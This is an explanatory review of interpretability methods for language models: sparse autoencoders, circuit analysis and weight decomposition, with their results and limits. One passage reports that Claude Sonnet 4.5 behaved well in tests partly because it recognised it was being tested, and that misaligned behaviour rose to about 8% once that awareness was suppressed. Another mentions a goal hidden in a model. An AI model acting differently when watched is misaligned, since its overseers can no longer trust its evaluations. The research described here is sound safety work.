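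sentiment = h₁ + ½h₂ and tense = ½h₁ + h₂.

| Change | Effect on sentiment | Effect on tense |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 with latent A | +2 | +1 |
| Add 2 with latent B | +1 | +2 |
| Do both | +3 | +3 |

The effects are perfectly additive, but each latent changes more than one property. The latents are separate at the layer where the researchers intervene, but later layers mix them again. An SAE can't prevent this because it is trained only to reconstruct one layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them.

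In the example, one can still change sentiment alone by adding 4/3 of latent A and subtracting 2/3 of latent B. Sentiment then changes by 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, and tense by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Additive side effects are therefore easier to correct than unpredictable ones, but correcting them requires measuring every property that should stay the same, and in a language model there could be thousands.

The study was limited to artificial sentences and four properties, and the researchers judged the effects by probes instead of by the text the models wrote. They also steered with a single latent, even though each property was spread over many. A combination of latents might have been more selective.

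### Comparison with simpler methods

A researcher who has labelled examples of a property can find a direction for it using less compute than training an SAE takes. They can train a linear probe, or use the difference in means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the property from the average on texts with it. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares such methods on known concepts, one at a time. According to Mueller and colleagues, benchmarks like this suggest that SAEs are generally worse than probes and differences in means. They recommend using labelled examples whenever the concept is known in advance.

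Google DeepMind's team predicted that a probe built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, because interpretable parts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports that this prediction was mostly false and that SAEs also performed poorly on tasks such as unlearning.

The team gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the steering vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

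Google DeepMind's team therefore made SAEs a lower priority. It thinks the results didn't justify how much effort the field was putting into them, though it doesn't consider them useless. It also gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of problems with measurable results. It now advises researchers to try prompting, probes and steering before anything more complicated. Some readers objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a measurable goal. The team accepts that this might be true and thinks part of the field should continue to work that way.

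Comparisons on known concepts also leave out the main advantage of SAEs, which is that they need no labels. A probe can detect only what a researcher thought to look for. The DeepMind team credits SAEs with several unexpected findings, including that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that they can plan ahead without mentioning it in their output. Researchers have also used SAEs to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model. Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two colleagues took the same position in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

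The 2026 results support using sparse autoencoders to discover features more than they support using them to control models. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in their largest SAE for one model, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Researchers can now check whether latents reappear across seeds to see which discoveries are likely to be accidents of one training run. But steering with a latent that reappears in every run can still have side effects, and neither Peng and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues tested steering with the stable latents.

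## Can circuit analysis isolate the computation behind one behaviour?

Circuit analysis can find a small part of a language model that reproduces one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. It is much harder to show that no other part could do the same, or that this part does nothing else. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for a behaviour from the prompt to the answer, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model.

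### Patching one activation

GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, saving every activation.
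2. A corrupted run on a similar prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example one with three unrelated names.
3. A patched run, which repeats one of the first two but takes the activation of a single part from the other.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes one token e^d times as likely as another. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 in the clean run, and the lead falls to 1 when one head's output is replaced with its output from the corrupted run, that head was carrying information the model needed. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer.

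Patching removes less information than setting a head to zero, because it preserves whatever the two prompts share. The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. If the prompts differ only in who gives the drink, patching finds the parts that distinguish the two names, but not those that only indicate that a name should come next.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen later parts and leaves its other effects alone. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps:

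1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. Four heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the next group away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two further heads lower the scores of the names they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. The researchers suspect these heads help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

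If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

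Some of the heads in step 1 are induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B … A", they promote "B". In this circuit, they mainly supply the position of the repeated name. Removing them to damage this behaviour would therefore probably also impair the model's ability to continue repeated sequences.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's 26 heads by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the MLPs intact. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model fail the task, so the 26 heads aren't enough by themselves.

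Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C. The researchers proposed three tests:

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The values differed by 0.46, with F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness: if we remove the same set of heads K from both, F(C without K) and F(M without K) should stay close.
- Minimality: each head in the circuit should matter, at least once some of the others are gone. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of F(M).

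Completeness is meant to reveal backup parts like those described earlier, which faithfulness can miss. If a researcher has found only one of two parallel circuits, removing it from both C and M leaves C empty while the model still works.

The indirect-object circuit failed the hardest version of this test. Removing random heads or whole groups revealed no large gap, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Earlier, the team had removed all three name movers, the most obvious target for anyone trying to delete the behaviour. The logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, and the team added eight of these backups to the circuit.

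### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats heads and MLPs as points in a network and the connections between them as edges. Starting from the output, it patches one edge at a time with its value from the corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

KL(p_model ‖ p_circuit without the edge) < τ,

where KL measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ gives a smaller, less accurate circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract 75 circuits. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster, because it applies the gradient estimate described earlier for neurons to all edges at once. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

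Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark to compare such methods. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and averages the distance from 1, so the best score is 0. The table gives scores that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report. The first column is for GPT-2 small and the others are for Llama 3.1 8B.

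| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, patching from a second prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, patching from a second prompt | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

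Patching from a second prompt usually worked better than patching with averages, but the benchmark also tests every circuit by patching from a second prompt, which favours that method.

A score near zero doesn't show that a tiny circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour. A method could fail at every size up to 1% of the edges and still score 0.01, because those sizes make up only about 1% of the range over which the benchmark averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, on a copying task, small EAP-IG circuits in their three largest models recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. The benchmark's scores also don't measure what else the chosen edges do, so they can't show that a behaviour is modular.

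A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a given concept in a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best.

### Circuits made of latents

Heads and MLPs each do many jobs, so a circuit built from them can leave several computations mixed together in one part. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from latents instead, using transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations before or after an MLP, a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation.

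In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ contains the latents that read it, ŷₗ is the estimate of the MLP's output, and the matrices E and D are the encoder and decoders. If a model strengthens the same signal over several layers, a single latent can represent the whole chain. This makes circuits shorter but can hide real steps. With one transcoder per layer, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other in turn, but the cross-layer transcoder didn't show this.

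Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". With a transcoder of 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on easier tokens.

A model whose output matches the original's half the time can't explain an individual answer. For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local version that copies the original's attention patterns and adds whatever the transcoder missed as fixed error terms. These changes guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

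The local version gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. With attention fixed, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For example, a latent with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

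### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. It completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows two lines of computation that meet:

1. The word "Dallas" activates latents for Dallas, and these activate latents for Texas.
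2. The word "capital" activates latents for capitals, and these activate latents that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas latents and the "name a capital" latents together activate latents that promote "Austin".

The graph also contains a path to "Austin" that skips the Texas step. The researchers checked this account by changing groups of latents in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
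| Suppress Dallas | Texas latents weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" latents weaken, while Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress "name a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

On this prompt, researchers can therefore change the state and the type of answer separately. They may not be able to remove either one without affecting other behaviour, because the model may also use the Texas latents for other facts about Texas.

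The model's method for 36 + 59 also has separable parts. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the final-digit path failed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 but not the 1 in 91, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

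### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and even those graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that lets other researchers draw such graphs.

The graphs predict many effects in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect on the second of ablating the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change, but errors grew quickly over later layers.

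The method copies attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Older work on attention heads could explain this step. The method has the same problem with multiple-choice questions. In one case, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that responds to text following "(B)", without showing how the model identified that option as the right one.

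Error terms can also hide the computation researchers are looking for. In one case, the model refused a garbled request for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder probably worked badly because the text was so unusual. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often concerns unusual prompts.

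Feature splitting limits how far a graph applies beyond its own prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specific latents. A graph from one prompt may therefore omit most of the latents that produce the same word on other prompts.

### Do different behaviours have different circuits?

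Circuits for related tasks often share many parts. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in a 2024 study, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, that the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. In Llama-2 7B, Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues found that the heads for one kind of pattern matching were enough to keep over 90% of accuracy on several steps of a reasoning task. This much reuse suggests that removing one task's heads would often damage another.

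Two tasks can share a head without sharing a computation, since they can use it through different connections. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its chosen parts, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The same team tested whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, separately for rarer and more common words. Overlap in the table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

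| Model | Overlap, similar word frequency | Overlap, different word frequency | Rare-word circuits tested on common words | Common-word circuits tested on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, two circuit searches on the same kind of words shared less than 40% of their edges, and changing the kind of words barely lowered the overlap. Edges that appeared in the circuits for only one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81–97% as much as with their own. In every model above 70M, a core of edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The team concludes that the different circuits carry out the same computation. As a check, the team trained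 small models to follow two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference.

A circuit may still lose accuracy on new prompts. The largest model's common-word circuits reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, probably because they were smaller and left out edges needed for harder cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite evidence that the original indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs from the same task.

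### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that perform the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Each circuit had to work with all edges outside it set to zero, and each new circuit was penalized for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

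Chen and colleagues argue that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their results partly contradict this. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit could do the task in isolation, but it didn't make up for the loss of the first in the full model. A behaviour therefore isn't always harder to remove when more than one circuit can produce it.

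The circuits also shared more than their pairwise overlap suggests. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random circuits of that size would almost certainly have shared none. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. The three edges connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to a single attention head, and that head to the output.

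That head is one of two that Wang and colleagues found working against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about which words to attend to, so it probably attends to all of them about equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method very different from the one Wang and colleagues described. Its success in isolation therefore doesn't show how the full model solves the task. However, the three edges do matter to the full model. Removing any one left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

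When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, the search failed on the task as a whole but still found good circuits for each order of the two names separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard methods for averaging over all examples of a task, which assumes without testing that the model processes them all the same way.

The circuits vary partly because the test they must pass is too weak. With another search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6% between runs, while circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token overlapped by at least 34%.

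### The choice of ablation

The circuit researchers find depends on how they switch off parts of the network. At the same threshold, ACDC circuits for the indirect-object task averaged 353 edges when Chen and colleagues replaced activations with those from a second prompt, and 2,195 when they replaced them with zeros.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that setting neurons to zero can give a misleading picture of what they do. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons but didn't use them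 to tell one country from another.

Yavuz then studied two-step questions, prompted by a demonstration from Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of a set of similar questions in three smaller models, and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This switched the preferred answer to the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. The effect carried over to rewordings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions.

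With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to switch the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small initial lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

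## Can the weights themselves be divided into separate mechanisms?

In small language models, researchers can divide the weights into thousands of pieces, most of which have recognisable functions. Editing a few of these pieces can remove or change a narrow behaviour with few side effects. However, the cleanest edits so far involve short memorised sequences, and running the method twice on the same model produces noticeably different pieces.

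### Why divide the weights?

A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates and may reach the same output in a different way. Even an accurate transcoder doesn't show researchers which of the model's own weights to change. If researchers divide the weights instead, the same model could run with any combination of the pieces as its weights.

This approach assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this: some weights read from directions in which the current activations are zero, and others feed neurons that stay off.

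The division is not obvious, because two mechanisms can share every entry of a matrix. Take the two neurons from the first section, n₁ = c + m and n₂ = c − m, where c stands for code and m for calculation. Suppose the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W that is the sum of two pieces:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Code piece | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Calculation piece | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
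| W | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |

Both pieces contribute to all four weights, so setting a single weight to zero damages both jobs. Subtracting one piece removes one job and leaves the other intact.

| Weights in use | Output for code only | Output for calculation only |
|---|---|---|
| All of W | (4, 2) | (2, 6) |
| W minus the code piece | (0, 0) | (2, 6) |
| W minus the calculation piece | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
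| W with its top-left weight set to zero | (1, 2) | (−1, 6) |

Each piece is a product of two vectors, UVᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with V and adds that multiple of U to the output. For the code piece, V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 1). Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The newer methods write every weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is the remainder that the pieces leave out. The number of pieces can exceed the number of rows or columns, so the method can also represent mechanisms in superposition.

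Many other pairs of pieces add up to the same W. One could split it into its two columns, for example, so that one piece reads only n₁ and the other only n₂. But a text with only code activates both neurons, so the network would need both pieces to process it. Researchers therefore look for pieces that meet four conditions:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for each input.
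- Ablating the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single piece.

Under the third condition, the network needs both of two pieces that cancel each other out. If they add 5 and −5 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. The condition also rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training text, like the SAE with unlimited latents described earlier, because the table would fail as soon as pieces belonging to other texts were partly on.

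### From gradients to adversarial ablation

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each component was as large as the whole network, so APD required a great deal of computing resources. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components to use for each input, and APD estimated each component's importance from gradients, which can be misleading.

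Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, divides each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, while a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. SPD also trains a function to predict the importance g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies the subcomponent by

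m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength. Training penalises high values of g and any change in the network's output, so g should stay high only where the network needs the subcomponent. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including some that APD could not handle in practice.

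Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combinations. When the team applied this kind of training to language models, an optimiser could find ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the reconstruction worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in the 2026 paper, therefore trains against ablations chosen to be as damaging as possible. It also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use, so one subcomponent that is active half the time receives a larger penalty than two that are each active a quarter of the time. This encourages VPD to split rank-one subcomponents that perform two unrelated functions.

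The test would be too strict if the optimiser could choose different ablations for each text. Suppose 100 idle circuits each leak 0.1 into an output, half with a positive sign and half with a negative one. The leaks cancel, but removing only the negative ones leaves a total of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count all these circuits as needed, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts. It then can't tailor them to the noise in one text.

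### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The team used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

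| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest ablated at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

For comparison, the SAE for GPT-4 described earlier reached 10% while replacing activations at only one layer, but the models are too different for a firm ranking.

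The decomposition only partly meets the third condition. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so ablating some combination of "unneeded" subcomponents ruins the model's predictions.

VPD's advantage over transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. Transcoders are usually trained to reconstruct each layer's activations, and those transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active units. That comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones beat VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. The next table shows the rise in loss, in nats, when per-layer transcoders or VPD replaced all four MLPs. "Clean" means each layer received the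 original model's activations, and "altered" means it received activations containing errors from earlier replacements.

| Method | Clean inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained on altered inputs had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP. VPD's stability is therefore better evidence than its score in any single column that it follows the model's own computation.

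VPD also largely avoids feature splitting. When the team raised the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. About 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one match in a transcoder eight times larger, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents over the same increase.

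Random ablation explains the difference. Suppose VPD split a mechanism into ten near-copies, each for a different kind of text. On any one text, the other nine would count as unneeded, so training would switch them on at random strengths. If they averaged half strength, the total output would be 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5 times the correct size. A transcoder avoids this problem because its unneeded latents are off.

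### Mechanisms that span several attention heads

Many of the experiments described earlier ablate whole attention heads. VPD suggests that some of the model's mechanisms are spread over several heads. An attention score is the dot product of a query, computed from the token that is looking back, and a key, computed from an earlier token. If x and y are the two tokens' activations, then without the adjustment for distance, the score in one head is a sum of terms

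(V_q · x)(U_q · U_k)(V_k · y),

with one term for each pair of query subcomponent q and key subcomponent k. V_q and V_k are the same for every head, but each head has its own part of U_q and U_k.

In the model's second layer, one such pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens. It does this through several heads, though one head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the immediately preceding token, looks responsible on its own. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to direct different heads to boundaries at different distances.

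Ablating a single head would therefore remove part of several mechanisms without completely removing any of them. Some mechanisms are less spread out, however. For example, a pair that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" operates mainly in one head.

### Six pieces or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still gives this prediction. If the set only has to work with everything else switched off, six subcomponents are enough. They form two paths:

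1. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the last layer.
2. Others respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it.

If the set must also withstand adversarial ablation of everything else, it needs 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" in each case.

| State of the other subcomponents | Set of 6 | Set of 150 |
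|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Randomly ablated | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarially ablated | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents make the model more confident than it normally is, partly because they leave out others that favour different words. Like the three-edge circuit in the previous section, they are sufficient in isolation but don't explain how the full model reaches its answer. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since its score drops under adversarial ablation.

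The gender path matters in the full model, where ablating its last subcomponent changed the top prediction to "his". A similar search for "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 found for the princess prompt. Most of the subcomponents are therefore used for both pronouns, and deleting all 150 to stop the model from predicting "her" would probably also damage its ability to predict "his".

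### Editing by hand

Since a subcomponent reads along V and writes along U, one can change what it does without changing when it does it. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the U of one of them with a vector that promotes the letter "o":

W′ = W + (U′ − U)Vᵀ.

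The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The team compared the edit's side effects with those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did, even though emoticons were a favourable case for manual editing. The researchers had chosen them because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that handled nothing else.

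In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) obtained more precise edits by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen texts. The subcomponents must reproduce the network's output on those texts without the remainder Δ. Δ stays on for all other text, so it can hold every mechanism that the chosen texts don't use.

The researchers tested this on a 12-layer model with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some used for only one of the two lines. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one line erased that line's completion, while predictions on other text stayed almost identical, with a KL divergence below 0.01. They also swapped the U vectors in two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "numpy"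 with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They had not trained the decomposition to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that it had found the connections the model uses. When they trained the decomposition without general text, ablating any subcomponent had serious side effects.

A broader capability was harder to remove. In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey isolated 1,638 subcomponents that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. With only these switched on, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages. They couldn't delete all 1,638 to remove CSS, because many were also active on other text. Instead, they ablated a few CSS-specific ones individually, such as one for indentation. This made CSS predictions worse and left predictions for other languages unchanged, but it doesn't show that the whole ability can be removed without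 affecting other languages. The method may also miss backup mechanisms, which can end up in Δ if the subcomponents reproduce the output without them.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

A cruder division sorts directions in the weights by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to stop a model from reciting its training data. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single memorised text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first matters far more to the memorised text, but its average curvature is 0.05, compared with 1 for the second. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised text first.

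To find these directions, the researchers rewrote each matrix as

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each vⱼ is a direction in the matrix's input activations, which have average squared size μⱼ along it. Each uᵢ is a direction in the loss gradients at the matrix's output, which have average squared size λᵢ along it. The curvature for each pair is approximately λᵢμⱼ. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

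The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses labelled examples to learn which MLP weights to switch off. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
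| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts with a source text supplied (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The curvature edit suppressed far more of the quotations, which were held out from both methods, but it also did much more harm to arithmetic and factual recall. Recall of rare facts fell most, with a 78% drop for facts about company chief executives. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Logical reasoning mostly survived, so the edit separates it from recitation quite well, but it damages arithmetic along with memorised text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model has memorised its sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that it uses for few other texts.

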